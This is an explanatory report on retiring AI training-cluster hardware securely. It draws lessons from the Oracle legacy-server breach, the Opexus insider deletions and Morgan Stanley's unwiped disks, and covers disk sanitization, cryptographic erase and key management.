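Unlike a link with an expiry date, a forgotten server keeps running until someone switches it off. On March 20, 2025, a hacker on a cybercrime forum offered to sell millions of records from Oracle, a large database and cloud company. The records supposedly concerned more than 140,000 tenants and included encrypted and hashed passwords.

Oracle immediately denied that anyone had breached Oracle Cloud. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack* reports that security firms then judged the leaked samples probably genuine, and that some customers confirmed the samples included their data. Oracle began privately telling customers there had been a breach, and on April 7 it started sending written notices.

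In the notices, Oracle said that Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), its current cloud service, had not been breached. It said a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers that were never part of OCI", but could not use the passwords because they were encrypted or hashed. Oracle also told some customers that the old system was last used in 2017, according to Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach*.

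Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, thought the servers probably belonged to Oracle Classic, the previous generation of Oracle's cloud. The denial would then be literally true but misleading. Techzine's *Oracle confirms data breach via outdated servers* reports that Beaumont called the denial wordplay. Oracle did not clarify which platform the servers belonged to.

The stolen data also included more than user names. According to Heise's *Oracle intrusion*, a sample that the German news site obtained from the attacker contained email addresses, several kinds of password hash, Oracle's internal tenant identifiers and the names of the affected systems.

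The 2017 date is the weakest part of Oracle's account. Heise found timestamps as recent as March 2025, and the hacker gave BleepingComputer data from the end of 2024. The break-in might explain some of the 2025 timestamps, because the security firm CybelAngel put the intruder's access as early as January of that year, according to Tech Monitor. It is much less likely to explain the 2024 data. Either some customers were still using the servers Oracle called "obsolete" after 2017, or other systems were still sending them login data.

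Oracle's claim about the passwords was better supported, since the hacker admitted being unable to crack them. But Max Solonski, a security expert who obtained one of the notices, pointed out that someone else might. A thief who has the hashes can hash likely passwords and look for a match as fast as their computers allow, without the lockout that a login page usually imposes after too many wrong guesses. This often works on short or common passwords, though long random ones can withstand it.

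In mid-April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) still described the scope of the incident as unconfirmed. The breach was the second that Oracle had acknowledged to clients within a month, according to Reuters' *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen*, which cited Bloomberg.

### Why a half-retired system is exposed

CybelAngel claimed that the intruder got in through a Java flaw from 2020. If so, the servers had probably gone unpatched for more than four years. People often stop patching a machine and reading its logs when they expect to switch it off soon. If the shutdown is repeatedly delayed, the machine may spend years unpatched and unmonitored while still connected to the network and holding all its data.

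Old credentials can also open newer systems. CISA warned that people write passwords and keys directly into scripts, configuration templates and automation tools, where they are hard to find and can give an intruder access for a long time. Training clusters depend heavily on such scripts. The one that copies the hospital letters into the file system may contain a password that somebody typed in years ago, which will work until it is changed. CISA recommends multi-factor authentication for users and administrators, but a script running unattended can't approve a login on a phone. Someone has to search the code for these credentials and replace them.

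Suppose the company moves the letters to a new cluster. It keeps the old file system and one login node running for a month in case the move missed something. The accelerators go to their next owner, and the team starts work on the new machines and forgets to switch off the old file system and login node. A year later, the login node still accepts the old accounts and can open every letter, but it has had no security updates since the move.

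To prevent this, the operator needs an inventory of live systems that doesn't rely on staff remembering them all. A network scan, the provider's bills and the power readings from each rack can reveal machines that staff have forgotten. Each entry should name an owner, the data and credentials on the machine, and the date it will be switched off. Until then, the machine should get the same patches and monitoring as any other. If nobody is willing to do that work, the machine should be switched off early.

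Before that, the operator should also check what still connects to it. If Oracle's servers were receiving new login data in 2024, checking their network traffic would have shown that they were less obsolete than the company believed.

### Opexus: 56 minutes of deletions

Opexus supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked there as engineers. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* reports that the company's checks had missed crimes both had pleaded guilty to in 2015, including conspiring to hack into the State Department. Opexus learned of the crimes in February 2025 and fired the brothers on February 18, during a call with its human resources staff.

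The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a detailed timeline of that evening, though all the times are approximate. Court papers refer to the employer only as "Company-1", but Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) identifies it as Opexus.

| Time (p.m.) | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 | Opexus dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account; his remote connection is already off or goes off by 4:55 |
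| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and deletes it |
| 4:58 | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear the database servers' logs |
| 5:14 | The brothers talk about a possible raid and about cleaning up |
| 5:44 | Muneeb asks the AI tool how to clear Windows logs |
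| 5:52 | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 | He copies about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that the deletions happened during the dismissal call. Prosecutors say the first came about six minutes after the dismissal. The accounts can both be right if the call went on long enough.

Muneeb deleted a database every 35 seconds on average, so closing his account by the end of the working day would have been far too late. Opexus cut off his brother's access almost at once, so it evidently had some procedure for this, but prosecutors do not explain why it failed for Muneeb. Perhaps nobody disabled his account, or someone did but he already had a connection open. Many systems check an account only at login, so an administrator has to end open sessions too.

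Closing the connection would not have protected the 1,805 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) files already on the laptop, which Muneeb still had that night. Prosecutors allege that an accomplice reinstalled the operating system on both brothers' laptops three days later, before Opexus got them back, which would have destroyed evidence. The detail in the timeline suggests that enough records survived elsewhere to reconstruct the events.

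Prosecutors also allege that Muneeb copied about 5,400 user names and passwords from the company's network and used them to log in to victims' email accounts hundreds of times. The last use in the indictment dates from December 2025, more than nine months after his dismissal. Disabling his own account could not have prevented this, because he was logging in with other people's credentials.

### What the courts have established

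Prosecutors charged both brothers with conspiring to damage computers and destroy records. They also charged Muneeb with computer fraud, theft of government records, identity theft and wire fraud, and Sohaib with trafficking in a password, illegally possessing firearms and witness tampering.

On April 15, 2026, Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The indictment contains two computer fraud counts against him, one for damaging a computer that held a Homeland Security database and one for obtaining EEOC information, so he presumably admitted to those. The wire fraud counts concern his use of the stolen passwords. He did not plead guilty to the charge that he stole tax records of at least 450 people from a copy of Internal Revenue Service data, so that charge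 remains an allegation. The total of 96 databases is the prosecutors' figure.

A federal jury convicted Sohaib on charges related to the deletions. The Department of Justice put his maximum sentence at 21 years. That is a poor measure of how serious the deletions were, because he had faced at most six years before prosecutors added the firearms and witness tampering charges. His sentencing was originally due on September 9. In July, the department listed a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026, without naming the defendant.

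An Opexus spokesperson admitted that the terminations "were not handled in an appropriate manner", SC Media reports. The company has since extended its standard background checks to ten years. A ten-year check would have covered the brothers' 2015 convictions when Opexus hired them in 2023 and 2024, but a check at the end of 2026 would not go back far enough to include them.

### Cutting access before giving notice

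The Opexus case supports withdrawing a person's access before telling them they are losing their job. A few minutes before is enough. If the lockout comes hours earlier, the person may notice and guess the reason. One administrator can disable the account, end its open sessions, cancel its tokens and lock the laptop remotely. Before the dismissal call begins, a colleague then checks from outside the network that none of the person's access still works. When a company dismisses two people who know each other, it should finish these steps for both before telling either one.

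This is an unpleasant way to treat people, most of whom would never do any harm. A company can make it less insulting by explaining the practice to everyone when they join and applying it to every dismissal.

Some administrators of an AI cluster could do more damage than Muneeb did, and do it faster, so the order in which access is withdrawn matters. In the running example, someone who controls the key management service could destroy the wrapping keys and make all 3.8 PB on the local disks unreadable within minutes. Control of the keys should therefore be withdrawn first, followed by permission to delete or export stored data. Requiring a second person to approve any of these actions would limit the damage if a withdrawal failed, as it did at Opexus.

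A planned retirement is more awkward, because the people who will lose their jobs may be the ones dismantling the cluster. They usually know months ahead and need access to do the work, so the company can't take them by surprise, but it can reduce their permissions as each stage ends. For example, once someone has checked the copy of the hospital letters on the new cluster, the old team no longer needs to read the originals. Staff who move to another project should lose their old permissions in the same way, though this needn't be secret.

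Revoking access at the moment of dismissal doesn't recover what someone has already taken. Prosecutors allege that Sohaib passed on a password for an EEOC system on February 1, 17 days before the dismissal. When an administrator leaves, the operator should also change every shared password and storage key that the person could have read, including those in scripts.

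## Morgan Stanley's retired servers and disks

Changing passwords and storage keys does not protect unencrypted data on a disk that has already been removed from the data centre. In 2016, the wealth management business of Morgan Stanley, a large US bank, closed its two primary data centres. It hired a moving company to take the equipment away and have the data destroyed. The moving company sold disks that still held customer records, and Morgan Stanley learned of it a year later from one of the buyers.

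The disks held financial records and had nothing to do with AI. But the owner of a retired training cluster must also get a large number of disks out of a building and make sure nobody can read them afterwards.

### What left the buildings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, gives the fullest account in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022). Morgan Stanley settled without admitting or denying the findings. The movers handled about 4,900 devices, many of which stored no data. The sensitive part was 53 disk arrays containing about 1,000 hard disks, plus about 8,000 backup tapes.

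In October 2017, an IT consultant in Oklahoma told Morgan Stanley by email that he had bought disks from an online auction site and could read the bank's data on them. Morgan Stanley bought the disks back. In June 2021 it obtained another 14 disks from a later buyer, and 13 of them together held at least 140,000 pieces of customer information. Most of the disks were still missing when the SEC published its order. The only evidence that anyone destroyed the 8,000 tapes is an email written 18 months after the supposed incineration.

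Morgan Stanley notified about 15 million customers in July 2020. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Security Lapses Affected Personal Information Belonging to More than 755,000 NJ Residents* (2023) gives a figure of 3.37 million people nationwide. Neither regulator explains the difference. A company that has lost its disks can't check what was on them, so it may have to warn many people whose records were never exposed.

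The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US bank regulator, fined two Morgan Stanley banks $60 million in its *Consent Order* (2020). The SEC imposed a $35 million penalty in 2022, and Morgan Stanley settled with six states for $6.5 million in 2023, for a total of $101.5 million.

### Where the chain of custody broke

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held each device and what they did with it. Morgan Stanley had a reasonable plan for maintaining one. The moving company had bid for the work with a specialist electronics disposal firm. Under a 2014 contract, the disposal firm would wipe the disks or degauss them (erase them with a strong magnetic field) and resell them, and Morgan Stanley would receive 60 to 70% of the proceeds. Early in the project, the moving company dropped the disposal firm and began selling unwiped disks to another company, which resold them.

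| Step | Planned control | What happened | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A report listing every device collected | Tracking stopped when the disposal firm left; the OCC found no proper inventory of the customer data on the devices | Data centre staff, before anything left |
| Removal and transport | Disks from one array travel separately or under secure transport | Disks travelled together, still in their shelves | Anyone watching the loading |
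| Subcontractor | Morgan Stanley approves each firm | It had formally approved neither the disposal firm nor the buyer | Managers, when entries in the disposal firm's database stopped |
| Wiping | The disposal firm wipes or degausses each disk | Nobody wiped the disks after the switch, but the moving company still charged for it | Whoever approved the invoices |
| Certificate | A certificate of destruction for each destroyed device | The buyer's papers said only that it had taken possession and accepted the risk of loss | Whoever received them |
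| Resale | Wiped disks only, with a share for Morgan Stanley | Unwiped disks went to auction, and Morgan Stanley apparently never received or asked for its share | Finance staff |

Most of these checks needed no technical skill. Morgan Stanley had direct access to the disposal firm's database but never looked at it. The buyer's papers were on the buyer's own letterhead and were titled "Certificates of Indemnification". The moving company forwarded them as certificates of destruction, and Morgan Stanley did not review them.

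The buyer had the equipment to wipe the disks, but it understood that someone else had already wiped them. It also believed it was bidding in an auction, although the moving company had approached no other bidders.

The bank's own risk reviewers missed all of this. Their 2013 assessment described the company's services as trucking and storage. They rated the remaining risk as "Moderate" in 2015 and 2016, then lowered the rating to "Low" in May 2017, two months after the bank had learned of problems with the company's records.

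Even if somebody reads a certificate of destruction, it may not prove that the right disks were destroyed. In 2017, the moving company supplied one for 61 servers from an office in New Jersey. Morgan Stanley's rules required the certificate to identify each of the 244 disks inside them, so it asked for a new one. The serial numbers on the new certificate didn't match Morgan Stanley's records, because each disk had several serial numbers and the two companies had recorded different ones. By then the disks had been destroyed, and Morgan Stanley had to get the manufacturers' help to confirm that they had been its own.

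### Encryption that started too late

The second incident involved small servers in the bank's branches. They stored fragments of recently opened documents so that staff didn't have to fetch the documents from a data centre each time. The cache on a training node's local disk serves much the same purpose.

In 2019, Morgan Stanley retired about 500 of these servers in a hardware replacement. When it checked its records in February 2020, it could not find four of them. In 2021, it did a wider inventory that included servers retired earlier and found that another 38 were missing. S&P Global, summarising a Reuters report on a customer lawsuit, says the company later recovered the servers missing from 2019. In its order, the SEC counts all 42 as missing and mentions no recovery.

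The servers could encrypt their disks, but Morgan Stanley did not turn encryption on until 2018. To protect data already on a disk, encryption software has to read each old block and rewrite it in encrypted form. Because of a manufacturer's flaw, the software on these servers encrypted only newly written data, so older data stayed readable until it was overwritten. The SEC found that Morgan Stanley had failed to monitor this.

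Such a flaw would leave a training dataset more exposed than office documents, because a node may copy the dataset to its disk once and then only read it. If the operator in the running example filled the 30 TB caches before turning on encryption, the hospital letters could stay readable for the life of the cluster, even though every settings page listed encryption as active. Destroying the encryption keys later to erase the disks would leave those letters readable too.

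The operator should therefore turn on encryption before the first letter arrives. If it is too late for that, the operator can erase each disk, turn on encryption and refill the disk from shared storage, because the caches are only copies. To check the result, an engineer can connect one disk to another machine without its key and search the raw contents for a sentence known to be in the dataset.

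### A custody record for 128 disks

The six states concluded that adequate inventories and control of vendors could have prevented both incidents. Under the Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023), Morgan Stanley must record, where possible, the name, owner, location and serial number of all hardware that holds customers' personal information. For the cluster in the running example, the inventory should also include each disk's node and slot, and every serial number on the disk.

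The inventory should include disks that have already been removed. If 1% of the 128 disks fail each year, technicians will have replaced about five within four years. An inventory made on the day of the shutdown would list the 128 disks then installed and miss those five.

The list also has to be kept up to date as the disks move. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reports that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has lost track of thousands of USB sticks, external disks and other portable storage devices that it had registered for use. The agency admitted that its system had not been robust enough to track them. Some of the missing devices may contain intercepted communications.

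The safest time to wipe the disks is before anyone removes them, while the operator still controls the nodes. The movers then carry empty disks, so their honesty matters much less. If Morgan Stanley had wiped its arrays in place, the unapproved sale would have cost it its share of the proceeds but exposed no data.

Someone then has to check that the disks were wiped. Morgan Stanley's policy for backup tapes called for random sampling, but the firm never sampled the 40,000 tapes the moving company handled. Sampling reliably detects a failure that affects many disks, but it can easily miss one that affects only a few. If a contractor skipped half of the 128 disks, a random sample of ten would miss the problem less than 0.1% of the time. If the contractor skipped ten disks, the sample would miss them all about 43% of the time, and it would miss a single skipped disk 92% of the time. One disk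 may hold the entire dataset, and losing even one can be serious. Kyushu Electric Power lost a single drive with data on 10.9 million clients (Moore, 2026, *Japanese electricity giant apologises*). The operator should therefore test all 128 disks.

Separating the disks gives less protection. Morgan Stanley's arrays used striping, which cuts data into pieces and spreads them across several disks, so its policy was for staff to transport the disks separately. The local disks in the running example store whole files, so separating them gives no protection. The shared file system may well use striping, but if each piece is 1 MB, one disk still contains runs of tokenised text longer than a novel.

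At each handover, both sides should count the disks and sign for them by serial number. The operator should pay the contractor only after matching a certificate to every line of the inventory. The states' settlement also requires Morgan Stanley to extend its security terms to subcontractors. A contractor could still hide a subcontractor, but withholding payment would give it a reason to produce the right certificates.

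### Failed disks returned under warranty

A cluster's owner also retires disks one at a time, when a disk fails and a technician sends it back for a replacement. The owner often can't wipe a failed disk because it no longer responds to commands, but the data may still be intact if the fault is in the electronics that control the disk.

In *Oddał uszkodzony dysk Amazonowi*, Lis (2026) reports that Bartosz Malinowski, a customer in Poland, returned a failed 2 TB solid-state drive to Amazon for a refund. Nearly two years later, in November 2026, a stranger in Germany wrote that he had bought the drive on eBay and found Malinowski's family photographs, identity documents and financial records on it. He had needed no special tools to open them. Amazon's policy requires suppliers to wipe the used devices it returns to them, but nobody has established how the drive reached the seller or whether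 the policy applied. The story rests on one customer's account. If it is accurate, the drive was either repaired or never completely broken, and somebody resold it without wiping it properly.

The simplest protection is to keep failed disks and give up the refund. Many server manufacturers sell a service contract that allows this. Without one, keeping a disk costs whatever the warranty would have provided, and warranties have become less generous during the current storage shortage. *Louis Rossmann is suing Samsung after firm offers $330 refund* (Klotz, 2026) describes a customer whose failed 4 TB drive was then selling for $949. Some manufacturers have no replacements (*SK hynix runs out of replacement SSDs*, Tom's Hardware). A loss of even a few thousand dollars is small when the disk may hold every hospital letter.

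Returning a disk is much safer if it was encrypted from its first day and the key is stored elsewhere. A technician who sends a whole node away for repair, as Zyphra's team did, should first remove the disk or make sure its key stays behind.

### What buyers find on second-hand equipment

Other large corporations besides Morgan Stanley have also let readable disks reach the market. *Is Your Data Gone?* (2015) reviews earlier studies, including one from 2007 in which Valli and Woodward examined 84 disks from large corporations. They found significant exposure of sensitive data on 23 (27%).

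There is less recent evidence on company equipment. ESET, a security company, bought 18 used routers made for large networks and examined the data left on them. SecurityWeek's *Enterprises Exposed to Hacker Attacks Due to Failure to Wipe Discarded Routers* reports that nine still had their complete configuration and only five had been properly wiped. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers discover sensitive corporate data on decommissioned routers*, all nine contained enough information to identify their former owner, as well as credentials for private network connections or hashed administrator passwords. Two contained customer data.

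Eighteen devices are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the study shows that equipment without a dataset can still expose the means to access one. The inventory of a retired cluster should therefore cover its network equipment as well as its disks.

The most recent figures for disks come from Secure Data Recovery, a company that sells data recovery and so benefits from alarming results. Its *Hidden Danger of Unsanitized Hard Drives* reports that sellers had properly wiped only 30.7% of the used hard disks it tested. Its engineers recovered more than six million files from 42 disks, and another 37 were damaged or encrypted. Together, these figures imply a sample of 114 disks. The company estimated that it could also recover data from most of the 37, but encryption should prevent this when the key is missing.

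These researchers all bought their equipment on the open market, so their samples exclude devices that owners destroyed or kept. The rates show what a buyer can expect to find, but the share of all retired disks that leak data is probably lower.

Breaking a drive's circuit board can leave its data recoverable, because recyclers can remove the memory chips and sell them. In *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, Schneider, Fukami and colleagues (2025) examined 1,211 cheap USB drives sold as new and recovered earlier data from 76 of them, about 6%. They attribute this data to reused chips, and found no sign of reuse in 435 expensive drives. Anyone who destroys a solid-state drive therefore has to destroy its memory chips too.

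### Destroying disks or reusing them

The states' settlement requires Morgan Stanley to continue destroying devices that hold customer data, on its own premises where possible, and to forbid disposal firms by contract from reselling or donating them. This is understandable after what happened, but applying the same rule to a training cluster would be expensive.

Klotz reports a price of $949 for 4 TB. At that rate, a 30 TB disk would cost about $7,100 and all 128 about $910,000. This is a rough upper figure for what the operator would lose by shredding them, since data centre disks have different prices and used ones sell for less. The scrap would weigh little, but the larger waste is 3.8 PB of working storage, which a manufacturer would have to replace during a shortage.

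If a leak would cost as much as Morgan Stanley's penalties, shredding $910,000 worth of disks would be worth it if it removed a leak risk of about 0.9% or more. The risk is far higher than that when an unsupervised contractor holds unwiped disks. It should be lower for disks that were encrypted from the start, wiped in place and tested one by one, so reusing those makes more sense. A smaller leak would probably cost less, which also favours reuse.

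Destroying disks doesn't remove the need for supervision either, unless it happens on site. The data stays readable until the disk is shredded, and a contractor can sell the disk and still bill for shredding it. High resale prices make that more tempting. Morgan Stanley's policy allowed a vendor to hold backup tapes for at most 24 hours before destroying them, but none of the 40,000 tapes was destroyed in that time.

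A sensible rule for the running example is to reuse the disks that pass the test, preferably within the same organisation, and to shred on site any that fail or don't respond. If the contract with the hospitals requires destruction, the operator should shred every disk, but still wipe it first.

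## Erasing data by destroying its keys

An operator who wants to reuse or sell an encrypted disk can use cryptographic erase, which destroys the keys and leaves the encrypted data in place. It is very fast and works even on disks the operator can't reach, but it fails if any usable copy of the key survives.

The main US guide to erasing storage is NIST's Special Publication 800-88. NIST published the final text of Revision 2 in September 2025, two months after releasing a public draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). The final text drops most of the 2014 edition's technical detail and refers readers to another standard, IEEE 2883, for individual techniques, but it expands the guidance on cryptographic erase (NIST, 2025).

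### Clear, purge and destroy

In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish three sanitization methods. Clearing a disk replaces the data in every location its user can address, usually by overwriting it. This prevents recovery by someone who reads the disk through its normal connection with simple tools. Purging a disk makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, while leaving the disk potentially usable. Destroying a disk gives the same protection, but the disk can never store data again.

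Overwriting a solid-state drive only clears it, because old data can remain in cells that the overwriting program can't address. Flash cells wear out after a limited number of writes, so the drive spreads writes evenly across them. When a program overwrites a file, the drive usually puts the new data in fresh cells and marks the old ones as free. The old data stays there until the drive erases those cells.

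Drives also have spare capacity that users never see. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 GB of cells, of which the user can address 900 GB. With the same proportions, a 30 TB disk in the running example would have another 4.1 TB hidden. Each time the node replaced its cached files, pieces of the old hospital letters could end up there, and overwriting all 30 TB might not remove them.

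Some organisations used to overwrite hard disks as many as 39 times, but the draft advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection. The drive's own sanitize commands are a better option because they can reach the hidden cells, though the operator then has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly.

Physical methods have limits too. Degaussing doesn't erase flash memory, and older degaussers may be too weak for newer hard disks. The draft also advises against shredding or pulverising media unless the data is in the lowest security category, because data is now stored so densely that a small fragment can hold a lot of it. Shredding the failed disks in the running example on site stops anyone from reselling them, but the operator should then have the pieces melted or incinerated.

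| Method | Category | Time for one 30 TB disk | Hidden flash cells | Disk reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overwrite | Clear | 100 minutes at 5 GB per second | May keep old data | Yes |
| The drive's block-erase command | Purge | Depends on the drive | Erased, if the command works properly | Yes |
| Cryptographic erase | Purge | A fraction of a second | Unreadable, if they held only encrypted data | Yes |
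| Melting or incineration | Destroy | Depends mainly on transport | Destroyed | No |

The difference in speed matters little in a planned retirement if all 128 nodes overwrite their disks at the same time, because the whole job then takes 100 minutes. One technician wiping the nodes one at a time would need almost nine days. Large hard disks in the shared storage also take much longer to overwrite. At 250 MB per second, overwriting 30 TB takes about 33 hours.

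The speed of cryptographic erase matters most in an emergency, when the operator may have only minutes before losing control of the building. In a planned retirement, its main advantage is that it works on data the operator can't overwrite.

### Which key to destroy

The operator in the running example can erase a disk by destroying either its data key or the wrapping key that protects it.

Self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything in their own hardware, make it fairly easy to destroy the data key because the drive can directly erase the location where it stores the key. This is harder with software encryption, which may store the encrypted data key in ordinary flash cells. If the software overwrites the key, the drive may write the new value somewhere else and leave the old one in a hidden cell.

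Destroying the wrapping key avoids this problem because it makes any old copy of the encrypted data key useless, wherever it is. This also works on a failed disk that no longer responds to commands, and on one that a technician has already returned under warranty, as long as the wrapping key was never on the disk.

If all 128 disks share one wrapping key, destroying it erases 3.8 PB at once. But the operator then can't erase a single failed disk this way without losing the data on the others. Giving each disk its own wrapping key solves this, and a key management service can easily handle 128 keys.

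Separate keys can also help when the operator needs to erase only some of the data. Suppose the letters come from 20 hospitals, and one withdraws its permission. If each hospital's letters have their own data key in object storage, the operator can destroy that hospital's key and keep the rest. Erasing the same letters from the tokenised copy is harder, because preprocessing programs usually mix text from all sources in the same files. The operator would have to rebuild that copy without the withdrawn letters and erase the old version.

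Cryptographic erase may be the only way to purge data from rented storage, because the customer can't send commands to the provider's physical disks and often doesn't know which ones hold its files. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore advise organisations to find out how they can purge such storage before putting sensitive data in it.

### The conditions for relying on it

The draft rules out cryptographic erase if anyone stored sensitive data on the disk and then turned on encryption without sanitizing the disk first, or if nobody knows whether this happened. Morgan Stanley's branch servers, where encryption stayed off for years, would have failed this test.

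The operator also has to destroy every copy of the keys. Copies can exist in backups of the key management service, in crash dumps, in snapshots of virtual machines and in escrow, where a trusted party keeps a spare in case the owner loses the original. A backup made last week could restore a wrapping key that the operator destroyed today.

An operator keeps spare copies of the keys so that it can restart the cluster after an accident without losing the data. These copies make erasure harder, because the operator has to find and destroy every one. Splitting a spare key among several people makes it harder to steal but gives the operator more pieces to track.

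In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against trusting cryptographic erase when backup or escrow copies of the keys exist, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where those copies were stored and managed. NIST says the final text clarifies when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable". This matters for the running example, where all the wrapping keys are kept outside the disks. The operator's case is strongest if a hardware security module creates each wrapping key and never releases it in readable form, and if a log lists every backup of the module. It is weakest if an administrator once exported a wrapping key to a file.

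Cryptographic erase is also hard to check afterwards. An overwritten disk returns zeros or whatever pattern the operator wrote, but a disk whose wrapping key has been destroyed contains the same random-looking bytes as before. An engineer can confirm that the node no longer unlocks the disk, but this doesn't prove that no other copy of the key exists. The proof has to come from records of when encryption started, where each key has been, and who destroyed it. US federal agencies must also use encryption modules that have passed NIST's validation programme.

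### Why cloud services delete keys slowly

Destroying a key takes a fraction of a second, but the large cloud key services delay it. AWS, Google and Microsoft's Azure all keep a key for days to months after the customer asks to delete it, depending on the service and its settings. During that time nobody can decrypt data with the key, but an authorised administrator can still restore it.

The wait is deliberate, because nobody can undo a completed deletion. An administrator might pick the wrong key or forget that an old checkpoint depends on a key, and an intruder or angry employee might delete keys to cause damage. The deletion request makes the key unusable, so programs that still need it fail, and staff have time to find out why and cancel the request. A dismissed administrator who tried to delete the keys in the running example would cause an outage but not a permanent loss.

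Disabling a key also stops anyone from using it, but the key stays in the service indefinitely unless someone deletes it, and it can be enabled again. Disabling is therefore better for a halt or a power-off, when the operator expects to need the data later. In a retirement, the operator can disable the key first, wait to see whether anything breaks, and then schedule the deletion.

The data is erased only when the waiting period ends. If the contract with the hospitals requires erasure by June 30 and the service waits 30 days, the operator has to schedule the deletion by May 31. Until the deletion takes effect, anyone with permission to cancel it can bring back every letter. Few people should have that permission, and the service should alert someone else if one of them uses it.

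An operator that owns its disks can also make each self-encrypting drive destroy its internal key immediately, and let the wrapping key expire later.

### Disks that stay readable

Disabling a wrapping key may have no immediate effect on a rented server, as on an owned node, because the data key is already in memory. The provider's host machine can keep the data key there for as long as the disk is attached.

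Some cloud services shut down a server when its wrapping key becomes unavailable, and others let it keep running. An operator should find out what theirs does before an emergency by disabling the key for a test disk and checking, over several hours, whether its files can still be opened.

If the server keeps running, the operator has to stop it too. Disabling the wrapping key before stopping the servers is safer, because a server that restarts automatically could otherwise fetch the data keys again before anyone disables the wrapping key.

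### Keys that disappear with the power

Some disks need no deletion request because their keys are temporary. On AWS servers with local disks, the hardware destroys each disk's key when the customer stops the server.

An operator can build something similar on its own cluster. At startup, each node generates a random data key for its cache disk and keeps it only in main memory, never writing it to a disk or sending it to the key management service. After a power-off, the key fades along with the rest of main memory, and 30 TB of cached letters become unreadable without anyone having to act. Many Linux systems already encrypt swap space, the part of a disk that holds overflow from main memory, in this way.

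The method suits caches because they hold only copies of data, but the nodes have to fetch that data again after a restart. If the shared file system can deliver 200 GB per second in total, refilling 128 full disks takes more than five hours. Training can usually begin before the caches are full, but it may run slowly at first.

Temporary keys don't protect the data in a halt, and may not protect it in a restart that keeps the power on. The operator also can't recover the disk's contents after a crash, so logs and checkpoints that investigators might need should be stored elsewhere.

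### What destroying a key doesn't reach

Destroying a key erases only the copies encrypted with it. The shutdown inventory should therefore list the key for each encrypted copy of the data, along with any unencrypted copies, such as a sample that a researcher exported to a laptop.

Someone may also have copied a data key while the cluster was running. The key is only 128 characters long when written out, so an administrator could photograph it on a screen. If that person later obtains the disk, they can decrypt it even if the wrapping key has been destroyed. Re-encrypting the disk with a new data key protects the data only if they have not already copied the ciphertext.

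Any checkpoints the operator keeps may still contain memorised text after the dataset's key is destroyed. But if the checkpoints share the dataset's wrapping key, destroying that key means losing the model along with the data. Each training run should have its own checkpoint key, so that the operator can decide separately what to do with the model.

### Ciphertext kept for a future attack

Cryptographic erase leaves the ciphertext in place, so it protects the data only until someone can break the encryption. A buyer could copy a second-hand disk and wait decades for a better attack, and medical letters about a child treated today may still be sensitive in 2100.

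According to Chandramouli and Hibbard, reading the erased data is as hard as guessing the key or breaking the encryption algorithm, whichever is easier. Disk encryption normally uses AES. With a 256-bit key, a machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 10^51 years on average to find the right one. A quantum computer could in theory reduce the search to about 2^128 steps, which would still take ten trillion years at the same speed. A flaw in AES could make the data easier to recover, but no publicly known flaw comes close to making recovery practical.

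The keys may be easier to attack than the data. Some systems encrypt a data key with public-key encryption such as RSA and store the encrypted key beside the data. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes this arrangement for files, where AES encrypts the file and RSA encrypts the AES key that accompanies it. The encrypted crash dumps recommended earlier could work the same way.

An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can calculate the private key, even after every copy of it has been destroyed. Destroying an AES wrapping key is more final, because the key is a random number and there is nothing to calculate it from once every copy is gone.

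### Attacks on RSA in late 2026

AI is helping people factor larger RSA numbers than before. On September 19, 2026, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit challenge number in *RSA-896*. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) identifies Weis as an Anthropic researcher who used the company's Claude model and idle GPUs. According to Eisele, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit RSA cheaper, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

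Current systems mostly use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, which Kovacs describes as still secure. This is consistent with the standard running-time formula for the number field sieve, the fastest published method for factoring numbers of this size. By that formula, a 2,048-bit number is roughly 35 billion times harder to factor than an 896-bit one. At the speed of the September record, factoring it would take about a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. This rough estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method. A large quantum computer would also break RSA.

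That assumption looks less safe than it did a few months ago. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies did not see "an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms.

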